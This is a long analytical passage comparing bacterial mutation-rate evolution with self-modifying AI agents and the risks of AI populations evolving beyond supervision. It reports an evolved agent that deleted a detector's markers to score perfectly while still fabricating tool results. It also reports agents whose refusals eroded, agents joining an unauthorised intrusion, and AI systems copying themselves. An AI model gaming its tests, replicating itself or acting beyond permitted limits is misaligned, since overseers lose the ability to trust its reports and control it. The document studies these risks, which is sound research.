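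The researchers let the clones evolve again many times from the same starting point. The winners' descendants usually overtook the losers', though not every time, according to Science News' *In evolution, last really can be first*. The two lineages had different mutations in the DNA-coiling gene *topA*. According to National Geographic's *Replaying evolution reveals the benefits of being slow and steady*, the losers' *topA* mutation cancelled the benefit of a later mutation in *spoT*. The winners could still benefit from that later mutation.

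The winners had a better starting point but mutated no more often than the losers. Selection did not favour their potential in advance. They had to survive while at a disadvantage, and they prevailed only when a *spoT* mutation raised their growth. With a smaller population or a larger disadvantage, the losers would probably have eliminated them first.

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey made whole lineages compete so that selection would act on the ability to evolve. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can form a mat on the surface of its medium by producing cellulose. Each lineage had to evolve back and forth between a type that produces cellulose and one that doesn't. The researchers began each round from a single cell, so the other type had to arise by new mutation. If it didn't appear in time, they replaced the lineage with a copy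 of a successful one.

Four groups of eight bacterial lineages evolved for up to three years. In two groups, the winning lineage had lost a DNA repair gene, and its mutation rate had risen 300-fold in one group and 350-fold in the other. A third group died out at its 48th transition.

In the remaining group, the winning lineage acquired extra copies of a seven-letter sequence in one regulatory gene. The DNA strands slip there during copying, as they do at the *mutL* repeat in the LTEE, and this slippage switches the gene off or on. With six copies, the gene mutated about 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor, while the rest of the genome kept its normal rate. Lineages died out in 26% of transitions before such mutations appeared and in 10% afterwards.

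This is strong evidence that selection can produce a useful mutation rate, and even direct it to the right place in the genome. It required an unusual setup in which the same challenge kept returning and the researchers replaced entire lineages that failed to meet it. Without replacement, all four groups would have died out early. The LTEE's environment never changes, so its bacteria gain nothing from switching back and forth. Sniegowski asked whether the repeats in *mutL* and *mutT* are themselves adaptations for changing the mutation rate. The LTEE cannot settle this, because slipping would occur at those repeats whatever their origin.

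Selection may also affect the size of genetic changes. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* summarises simulations by Earl and Deem in which proteins could change by single mutations or by swapping whole sections. Swaps came to dominate when the environment changed faster or by larger amounts.

### The mutation-rate catastrophe

On the by-product view, if hitchhiking can raise the mutation rate once, it can do so again in a population that is already hypermutable. Gerrish, Sniegowski and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the rate could keep rising until the population collapsed.

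Their argument, as Sniegowski presents it, runs as follows:

1. Many genes affect the mutation rate, and more mutations raise it than lower it.
2. A beneficial mutation in a hypermutable population sometimes arises in a cell with a second repair defect, and both spread together.
3. An antimutator usually arises in a cell that already carries an average load of harmful mutations. Its advantage appears only as its competitors accumulate more.
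4. Further defects can therefore spread before selection removes the earlier ones, and the rate ratchets upwards.
5. Above some rate, harmful mutations arise faster than selection can remove them, and fitness falls even if beneficial mutations still occur.

A simple calculation gives an upper limit for the last step. A bacterium leaves two daughters, and the genetic load multiplies average growth by e^−*U*, where *U* is the harmful mutation rate, so a population shrinks when

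2 × e^−*U* < 1

or *U* > ln 2, about 0.69. Population size does not enter into it, though beneficial mutations can delay or prevent the collapse.

*Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* (2011) reports that yeast with one copy of each chromosome tolerates 1,000 times the normal mutation rate, but dies out when each gene has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being knocked out per division. Yeast has roughly 1,000 genes it cannot live without, so at that rate a cell loses about one of them per division.

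The rise itself is harder to demonstrate. *Evolutionary Instability Of Genomic Mutation Rate* (2018), a doctoral thesis from Sniegowski's group, tested it in two ways. The first exposed *E. coli* without working *mutL* to three lethal antibiotics in turn. In one run, all nine survivors tested had a new *mutT* defect and mutated about ten times as fast as their hypermutable ancestor, as did the only survivor of the other run. Double mutators were ten times as likely to produce a resistant cell in each round, so they could become up to 1,000 times more common over three rounds. They did not take over when the researchers reversed the order and began with the antibiotic that killed the most cells.

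In the second test, 30 populations without *mutS* grew for about 900 generations with no antibiotic, and the researchers then measured the mutation rates of five cells from each. Of the 150 cells, 14 had a higher rate than the ancestor, 34 had a lower one, and 102 were about the same. In one population all five cells had higher rates, and in another all five had lower rates. Sniegowski reasonably counts the first population as support for repeated hitchhiking, but across all 30, cells with lower rates outnumbered cells with higher rates by more than two to one.

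In *Evolution of mutation rates in hypermutable populations of Escherichia coli*, Singh, Hyun and Sniegowski (2017) repeatedly regrew an extremely hypermutable strain from single cells for about 1,250 generations. Two lines died out on rich medium and nine on minimal medium. Most of the extinct lines had evolved even higher mutation rates, while most survivors had evolved lower ones. The experiment shows that a runaway mutation rate can kill a lineage. However, repeated single-cell bottlenecks remove nearly all selection, so it remains unclear whether hitchhiking would drive a large population to extinction.

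### Why the LTEE has not collapsed

By Lenski's estimate, the LTEE's hypermutators acquire 0.01 harmful mutations per genome per generation, so they would have to mutate about 70 times faster to reach the limit of 0.69.

Each further increase in the mutation rate would also reduce fitness more than the last. The first defect raised the mutation rate a hundredfold and eventually reduced fitness by about 1%. A second defect that raised it another tenfold would reduce fitness by a further 9%, for a much smaller proportional gain in mutation supply. If each harmful mutation slows growth by 1%, this extra load would cancel the advantage of a 5% beneficial mutation after about 80 generations, but the mutation needs about 290 to sweep. Early in the experiment, a mutation with a 10% benefit might have spread fast enough to carry a second defect with it. By the time most populations were hypermutable,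 benefits of that size were scarce. Lethal antibiotics remove this obstacle because they kill competing cells, so even slow-growing survivors can take over.

Four populations also evolved lower mutation rates, which moved them away from the catastrophe. Clune and colleagues offer a more general reason to doubt the runaway hypothesis. They point out that it seems to assume a smooth fitness landscape, and that mutation rates should fall on rugged ones. Their simulations support this, but their objection is weakest for the early LTEE, when improvements were plentiful. Sniegowski thinks the whole process would take too long to observe in a laboratory, so 85,000 generations without a collapse do not refute the hypothesis.

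### Raising the rate without foresight

A lineage that evolves a higher mutation rate should do well while further improvements are within easy reach. Because selection cannot anticipate future conditions, the lineage then carries that rate into conditions where it no longer helps, and recovers only if a variant with a lower rate arises and has time to spread. Selection can also reduce the rate too far. In Avida, lineages of digital organisms lost the ability to improve because lower mutation rates gave them an immediate advantage.

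Programmers who use simulated evolution to solve engineering problems have met the same difficulty. Many tried to let mutation rates evolve along with the solutions. According to Clune and colleagues, this worked on simple test problems, but on complex ones the rates generally settled at poor values. A high rate fixed in advance often does better, although the best rate differs from problem to problem. The programmer can choose a rate by comparing finished runs, but those results can't affect selection within a run.

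Evolution "has no foresight," Barrick told Science News. Rainey, by contrast, spoke of evolution gaining "what appears to be 'foresight'" in the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*. The two remarks are compatible, because the *Pseudomonas* lineages were prepared only for a challenge that their ancestors had already met dozens of times. That preparation evolved through the extinction of other lineages, and the group that died out at its 48th transition had also met the challenge repeatedly.

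## What counts as a mutation rate in a self-modifying AI system?

In a self-modifying AI system, the counterpart of a mutation rate is the variation rate, which is how often and by how much the system changes what it passes on to its copies. One number can describe a bacterium's mutation rate because a bacterium passes on one genome, but an AI system has several variation rates because it passes on several things that change in different ways.

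Most self-modifying AI systems are agents, which consist of a language model and a program that lets the model act. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted so that the model writes useful text. The program sends the model its instructions (prompts), runs the commands the model writes and saves notes for later tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides what an agent can change into its model, memory, tools and workflow. An agent may also pass on training examples that it writes for its successor.

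| What a copy receives | One change | Variation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A training update | Updates per version, and how far each one shifts the model's outputs |
| Program, including tools and workflow | An edit to the code | Edits per version, and how much code each one alters |
| Prompts | A rewritten instruction | Instructions changed per version |
| Stored memory | A note added or deleted | Notes changed per task |
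| Training data | An example added or removed | Share of the data that differs from the previous version's |

A self-modifying AI system's changes to itself have no common unit of size. Deleting one line of code can stop an agent from working, while a thousand new notes may make no difference. The most practical way to compare changes is to give the old and new versions the same tasks and measure how much their results differ.

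An agent can also change between copyings. Bacteria in the flask do not record useful lessons in their genes, but an agent can save what it learned from one task, and every later copy will start with it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works. For such systems it makes more sense to count changes per task than per copy.

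### How far the comparison with bacteria goes

| In the LTEE | In a lineage of AI systems |
|---|---|
| Genome | The weights, code, prompts, memory and training data that a copy receives |
| Mutation | Any change to these |
| DNA repair | Checks that reject a change before a copy inherits it |
| Hypermutator | A lineage that keeps far more changes per version than others do |
| Genetic load | Faults that pass the checks and accumulate |
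| Selective sweep | One version replacing the others |
| Hitchhiking | An unwanted change spreading because it is in the same version as a useful one |

The match is weakest for DNA repair, which removes copying errors whatever their effects. Breaking it therefore lets through useful and harmful mutations alike. A test can reject a change that makes an AI system worse and keep one that makes it better. If a lineage tries *n* changes per version and a share *q* of them passes its checks, its variation rate is

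*v* = *nq*

A broken mismatch repair gene raises *q*. An AI lineage can raise *n* instead and keep its checks strict.

Bacterial mutations also arise regardless of what the cell needs, whereas a self-modifying agent usually looks at what went wrong and proposes a fix, so a larger share of its changes should be useful. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, argues that selection need not favour selfish systems if people plan AI development intelligently, even in a ruthless market. That would change if AI systems reproduced and competed without human supervision, which the paper considers a possible grave danger.

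Developers can test a change before keeping it and reject a bad version before it has any descendants, but a small test can miss small faults. For a version that solves half of its tasks, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 2.2 on 500, so a change that lowers the success rate by one point will often pass the test. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 10,000 tasks. Faults too small for the test to detect can build up much as mildly harmful mutations do.

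Developers can also restore an exact copy of an earlier version. LTEE researchers can thaw an old sample, but the bacteria depend on rare reversals, such as the one that repaired *mutL* in Ara−2. Restoring a version helps only if someone notices the fault, and it cannot undo harm the faulty version has already done, such as leaking data.

Finally, useful parts can move between lineages, unlike in the LTEE. A developer can copy one tool from an agent into another without the rest, which breaks the linkage that hitchhiking needs. This works well for code, prompts and notes, which come in separate pieces. Copying a skill stored in the weights is much harder, because the same weights produce all of the model's behaviour. Copying can also spread faults. In tests by Shao and colleagues, agents failed to recognise and reject malicious tools from outside sources nearly 93% of the time.

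### A coding agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

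1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts ten coding tasks. The system discards it if it can no longer edit code.
5. Versions that still work join the archive and attempt 50 more tasks. The most promising attempt another 140.

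In the archive, a version's chance of becoming a parent depends on the share of tasks it solves, *α*, and on how many working children it already has, *c*. The chance is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *c*)

A version that solves half of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth, if neither has children yet. Once the better version has nine working children and the weaker one still has none, the two are about equally likely to become parents. Weak versions therefore keep some chance of having descendants.

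The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed, so only the agent's code varied, by one proposed improvement per copy. After 80 new versions, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, where o3-mini did the test tasks and Claude still wrote the changes, success rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included letting the agent replace a chosen passage instead of overwriting a whole file, and having it make several attempts at a task before picking the best.

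The researchers also ran the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a 50-task subset, of which the original agent solved 14%.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New versions that could still edit code (SWE-bench run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Best version is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |
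| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

Three runs of the complete system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a gap of 8 or 10 points is probably not due to chance alone.

The system without an archive barely improved. It always built on its latest version that could still edit code, so it discarded fatal changes but kept changes that merely made the agent worse. The complete system could return to any earlier version and could also keep a worse version that later proved useful. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored lower than its parent. Jeff Clune, a senior author of the paper, had found a similar problem with fitness valleys in Avida.

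About half of the new versions (51.3%) could still edit code. A bacterium divides into two daughters, so at that rate each cell would leave about 1.03 viable offspring, barely enough for the population to survive. At 32.5%, the population would die out. The agents do not face this limit because parents stay in the archive and can have any number of children. A failed copy only wastes computing time, though that waste is considerable, since one SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The 51.3% includes versions that worked but scored worse than their parents, so the share of changes that helped was smaller.

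The improved code also helped when the researchers ran it with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original. With the same model on Polyglot, the evolved agent solved 36.8% of tasks and the original solved 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot difference is too small to be much evidence.

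### A version that cheated the test

A further experiment showed how a self-modifying agent can defeat its own screening. The model inside the agent sometimes made up results for commands it had never run. Zhang and colleagues used the same system to evolve agents that did this less often. Their program added special markers to the record whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. Each agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks.

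In 150 rounds, one lineage reached a score of 1.67 by reducing the problem itself, for example by removing invented results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes by removing the markers the detector looked for, while the model went on inventing results. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents and told them to leave the markers alone. Such cheating was more common when they did not hide the code.

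Fitness in the LTEE is growth itself, so a cell cannot score well without growing. A test of an AI system measures a substitute for what its developers want, so changes that exploit the difference are counted as improvements. The archive did help here, because it recorded every change and so let the researchers find the one responsible.

### Judging a version by its descendants

A version's test score may also be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.44, depending on the method and benchmark, between each version's score and the best result that any of its descendants later reached. Similarly, in Ara−1, the lineage that eventually won was less fit at generation 500 than its rivals.

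Their system therefore scores a version together with all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. The score is the share of all their test attempts that succeeded:

passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

The system usually picks parents with high clade scores, but with some randomness so that it keeps trying others. After removing the test results that overlapped most directly with the outcome, Wang and colleagues found that clade scores correlated with later success at 0.51 to 0.87. Selecting whole lineages this way is close to what Barnett and colleagues did with *Pseudomonas*. It still involves no foresight, because a version's clade score adds no information beyond the version's own score until it has descendants.

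Starting from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the method reached 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% with the same number of test attempts but used 2.4 times as much processor time. The two-task difference in score could easily be luck. A longer run on all 500 tasks gives better evidence of improvement, with success rising from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the system had never used, the same agent went from 34.8% to 40.1%. Most of the gain was therefore real, although some may have been specific to the tasks used for selection.

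According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a third system in the comparison, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, always uses its best version so far to make the next change. It reached 50.0% on SWE-bench, but after 360 of its 800 test attempts its requests became too long for the model to process, and it could not modify itself any further.

In both Gödel machines, people fixed the rules for choosing parents and testing new versions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 system, and the earlier Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Such an edit is the closest counterpart to a mutation in a repair gene, because a lineage can inherit a different way of producing and checking changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a weaker form of this. Its agents got better at editing code, and 48.7% of their changes were fatal, compared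 with 67.5% of the original agent's.

### Safe behaviour that nobody selects for

An agent that improves at its tasks can lose other abilities, as the LTEE's hypermutators lost the ability to grow well on foods absent from the flasks. Shao and colleagues tested whether improving agents also lose safe behaviours, such as refusing to write harmful code.

One experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that saves strategies from past tasks. The researchers had it work through SWE-bench three times and then asked it for harmful code. Before it had any saved strategies, it refused 99.4% of these requests. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights did not change, so deleting the strategies would restore the earlier behaviour. The experiment tested one agent, only before and after, so it does not show whether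 refusals fell gradually.

Changes to the weights had a similar effect. In Absolute-Zero, a model writes its own coding problems and trains on solving them. Shao and colleagues trained two such models for 200 steps, testing their safety every ten, and found that it fell gradually. SEAgent is an agent that operates a computer and trains on tasks chosen according to its recent failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but afterward it did neither reliably.

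Random damage is unlikely to explain these losses, because the changes came from training or from notes that helped with other tasks. As in the hypermutators, nothing in the process rewarded the old behaviour. Adding safety tests to the screening would change that, but only for behaviour that someone thought to test.

Memory can also preserve misleading lessons. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's notes linked an action with past success. In one, a medical agent had often done well by reassuring people and suggesting deep breathing, and it gave the same advice to a user who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had worked before over the user's or company's interests in more than 60% of cases. The researchers designed the cases to elicit this behavior, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

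### Do unwanted traits spread with useful ones in training?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program rewards the attempts that succeed, and training makes similar outputs more likely. Outputs then play the part of cells in a population, and a trait that often occurs in rewarded outputs can spread even if nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that this process follows the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

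Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* Δ*s*]

Here *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is how strongly a given output shows it, and *ω* is the probability of that output after a training update divided by its probability before. The second term covers cases where the same output scores differently on the trait after the update. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.08 and of the others by 0.98. The covariance between flattery and the multiplier is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.016, so the share of flattering answers rises to 21.6%. If no answers flatter the user, the covariance is zero and flattery cannot spread.

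The researchers first simulated a trait that had no effect on reward but occurred more often in good answers. The trait spread, as a passenger mutation does, but it declined when it occurred more often in bad answers.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, where each question came with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. If the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. If they were right 10% or 25% of the time, it ignored them. The Price equation accounted for the change to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means following every wrong hint.

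In this second result, following the hint earns reward directly, because a hint that is right half of the time beats guessing among four options. The habit is therefore less like a hitchhiking mutation than a beneficial one that becomes harmful when the environment changes. Rewarding only correct answers did not prevent it. Soubki and colleagues suggest testing for unwanted traits throughout training and reducing the reward when they appear. The agent that deleted its markers shows the weakness of this remedy, since training may favour outputs that merely hide the trait.

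The Price equation explains a change after it has happened but does not predict the next one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related formula, the replicator equation, to predict changes from how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how strongly the reward favours it. With one constant fitted to a single run, the predicted gains in each part of the reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79 across 318 runs. In this formula, the reward rises in proportion to how much it varies between attempts at the same task, so progress slows as the attempts become more alike.

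Reinforcement learning, like bacterial evolution, needs a supply of variation. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes agents that should try a hammer when their usual tool, a key, fails. When a model almost never tried the hammer, training cut that small probability by a quarter to a half. When the model's earlier training text showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it.

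Safety researchers worry most about reward-seeking, in which a model aims at whatever its grader will score highly, whether or not its developers want that. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states that training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it selected. Reward-seeking could cause such behaviour on almost any task, whereas most skills help on only a few.

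*Physics of RL* turns this into a simple mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to take over. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, given the same amount of computing.

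Evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. If the prediction about varied training is right, Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect. Training copies of one open model on more and less varied task sets, with the same amount of computing, would test this.

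## Would an AI lineage gain or lose by changing itself faster?

An AI lineage would gain by changing itself faster if its tests caught nearly every harmful change, or if it had enough copies for selection to remove the damaged ones. A small lineage with mediocre tests would decline faster. The answer is least certain for AI systems that copy themselves without human control. Developers of today's self-modifying agents choose which versions to build on and can restore earlier ones, but in an uncontrolled population, a version would spread only by leaving more working copies than its rivals.

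### Would selection act on AI systems?

According to Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Farmer and Belin wrote in 1991 that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves. Farmer and Belin expected this evolution to be far faster than biological evolution, because the organisms would pass on what they had learned and design their innovations.

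Hendrycks (2023) applied the idea to AI risk in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and that competition among companies and armed forces would favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on that paper, bases the argument on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, they must pass on their traits, and some variants must spread faster than others.

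AI systems arguably meet these conditions already, as do dogs and wheat, which people breed. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich therefore replied in *The Selfish Machine* that the important question is who controls reproduction. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in an article on "evolvable AI", which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research announced in April 2026. In their "breeder" scenario people set the goals and control copying, while in their "ecosystem" scenario selection arises on its own. The second happens in Tierra, a simulation whose small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them.

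The two sides disagree about how reassuring it is that humans breed AI systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that farmers select for traits such as milk or fur colour, which do not affect their control over the animals, whereas developers select AI systems for the cognitive ability that could end human control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have long outplayed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That comparison is weak because a chess program acts only on a board. His other reply, that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, is better evidence that breeding currently works against such traits. Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without supervision would be dangerous.

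### How close are such populations?

None of these researchers reports a population of AI systems that sustains itself without people. In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry pointed out in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting and have made unauthorised copies, but said this was "not yet a consequence of evolution". Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents acted together outside their permitted limits, but a self-sustaining population also has to replace the members it loses.

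Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, express that requirement as an equation:

*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N* (*κp*(*N*) − *μ*)

Here *N* is the number of active systems and *τ* is the duration of one joint attempt to add more. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), and a success adds *κ* systems per existing member. During *τ*, the population loses a share *μ* of its members, for example because people shut them down or their computing budget runs out. The population grows only if *p*(*N*) exceeds *μ*/*κ*.

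If AI systems work separately, their number affects neither their chance of success nor whether the group grows or shrinks. If they collaborate, larger groups succeed more often, so a group must exceed a certain size to grow. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to maintain its size, and each doubling of the group lowers its chance of failure by about 2.4%. Groups smaller than about 463 therefore shrink, and larger ones grow.

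Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not claim that any current population is near such a threshold. Nobody has measured the quantities needed to locate it. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents. Boudry thinks that AI systems will probably escape human control at some point, by accident or through someone's malice, but sees no sign that present techniques are bringing this close. The evidence is enough to take the scenario seriously, but not to conclude that it is under way.

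### What one change is worth

The following calculation is illustrative, and none of its numbers comes from a real system. Suppose a change that an AI system makes to itself

- helps with probability *b* = 0.01, and then raises fitness by *s* = 0.10
- harms with probability *d* = 0.3, and then lowers fitness by *h* = 0.05
- otherwise has no effect.

Fitness here means the number of working copies that a version leaves, relative to its rivals. Tests catch a share *c* of the harmful changes before the lineage keeps them. The expected result of one change is

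*bs* − *d*(1 − *c*)*h* = 0.001 − 0.015(1 − *c*)

The average change lowers fitness unless tests catch more than about 93% of the harm (*c*). Without tests, each change lowers fitness by 1.4% on average, so a lineage that made ten changes per copying cycle would lose about 13% of its fitness per cycle, compared with 1.4% if it made one. If tests caught 99% of the harm, ten changes per cycle would raise fitness by about 0.85%. Changing faster makes the expected gain or loss larger but does not change its sign.

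Better tests can therefore be worth more than faster change, but small faults need very large tests.

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao reach the more favourable conclusion that generating more variants always speeds adaptation. This is because every variant in their model moves some random distance towards the best behaviour, and an evaluator keeps the one that gets closest, so no change ever does harm. Even then, the returns shrink quickly. In their simulations, an agent needed 6.2 generations to remove 99% of the loss caused by a changed environment when it tried one variant per generation, and 3.9 when it tried ten.

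The analysis also covers an agent that aims to save resources rather than adapt quickly. The resources it uses are proportional to (1 + *kn*) divided by the rate of adaptation, where *n* is the number of variants per generation and *k* is the resources needed for one variant relative to a round of ordinary learning. With the simulations' settings and a *k* of 0.1, three variants per generation use the fewest resources. The best number falls as each variant requires more resources, and also as the problem becomes harder, because each attempt then achieves less.

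### How copies change the result

An expected value describes a lineage that consists of a single copy. With several competing copies, selection can keep the good outcomes and discard the bad ones. If each of *N* copies makes one change, the chance that at least one improves is

1 − (1 − *b*)^*N*

This formula has the same form as the one Raynes and Weinreich used for groups of mutators. It gives about 10% for 10 copies, 63% for 100 and more than 99.9% for 1,000.

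An improved copy still has to spread, though, and a damaged copy may spread by accident. For a change with effect *s* that begins in one copy out of *N*, the standard formula for the chance of taking over is

(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

For harmful changes, *s* is negative. The table applies the formula to the example and adds the share of harm that tests must catch for the lineage to break even.

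| Competing copies | Chance that a helpful change takes over | Chance that a missed harmful change takes over | Harm that tests must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 10 | 21% | 6% | 77% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.6% | 25% |
| 100 | 18% | 0.0005% | None |

Selection can therefore replace tests, and in this example it needs surprisingly few copies to do so. But the copies must compete. If a failing copy keeps its computer and copies itself as often as the others, selection won't remove it.

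The table also assumes that each change spreads or disappears before the next one arrives, which is the assumption a fast-changing lineage breaks. When copies make many changes per cycle, harmful ones hitchhike with helpful ones. The chance that a copy has at least one improvement and no missed harm after *k* changes is

(1 − *m*)^*k* − (1 − *m* − *b*)^*k*

where *m* = *d*(1 − *c*) is the chance that a change does harm and passes the tests.

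| Harm that tests catch | Best number of changes per copy | Copies with an improvement and no missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.4% |
| 90% | 28 | 11% |
| 99% | 146 | 50% |

Without tests, making more than three changes before selection acts lowers a copy's chance of gaining an improvement without also picking up harm. Good tests raise that limit about fiftyfold. Having more copies produces more successes at every rate of change but does not alter the best number of changes per copy. Even a large population collapses if harm arises faster than selection can remove it. Below that point, larger populations do better with higher rates. In the simulations in *Impacts of mutation effects and population size on mutation rate*, large populations evolved higher optimal mutation rates than small ones, other things being equal.

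A lineage can also protect itself by keeping some copies unchanged. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models systems that design their successors, so one generation may have almost nothing in common with the last. Fitness in this model can fall to zero. But if every version has a chance of at least *η* of producing a successor as fit as itself, the lineage's long-run growth factor is at least *η* times the best fitness it can reach. Suppose the best reachable version would leave 1.5 copies per cycle. An *η* of 0.8 then guarantees a factor of 1.2, so the lineage grows, while an *η* of 0.5 guarantees only 0.75, which does not rule out decline.

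The LTEE's hypermutators had this protection automatically because most of their offspring carried no new point mutation. An AI system that completely redesigned itself each time it was copied would have to arrange this protection deliberately.

### When conditions keep changing

A lineage has the strongest reason to change quickly when its surroundings have changed. Lo and Zhao simulated this with a population whose members choose between two actions, only one of which works in each generation. The probability that the first action works rises from 40% to 60%, and one member in 10,000 already behaves in a way suited to the new odds. The others lose about 8% of their growth per generation until they adapt.

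A population that adapts only through the spread of its well-suited members needs about 145 generations to remove 99% of this loss. If the other members also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and passing on the result, it needs 22. Adding one tested variant per generation cuts that to 6.2. If no member suits the new odds at the start, a population relying on selection alone never adapts, because Lo and Zhao leave out mutation.

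Suppose defenders change the conditions every 50 generations. Selection alone needs about 125 generations to remove even 90% of the loss, so it would never catch up, but the learning populations would recover each time. Fast change helps most when a population would otherwise go extinct, as in evolutionary rescue in bacteria.

Variation also protects against shared failures. Copies with the same weights and infrastructure can all fail at once, as Lo and Zhao emphasise in their paper on coevolution. In their models, a lineage whose members all take the same action dies out the first time that action fails, but a lineage survives if its members are split between two actions. This benefit comes from differences among copies, which a lineage could maintain without changing any faster.

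Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare human countermeasures with antibiotics in a passage that Boudry quotes. Any control that is not fully effective leaves behind the systems that best withstand it, so it favours lineages that can produce such systems. But countermeasures also reduce the number of copies, which removes the main advantage of changing quickly. In the illustrative example, a lineage with 100 copies needs no tests, but if it is cut to 10 copies it needs tests that catch 77% of the harm. Yeast mutators also lost their advantage when few cells survived each transfer.

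Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. Boudry's main reason is that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. The comparison holds only while defenders adapt about as fast as the systems they are fighting, and Boudry makes an exception for an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond. Whether faster self-change would benefit the lineage is therefore part of the disagreement about whether the arms race would stay balanced. Today's computer viruses are a poor guide to this because they do not learn.

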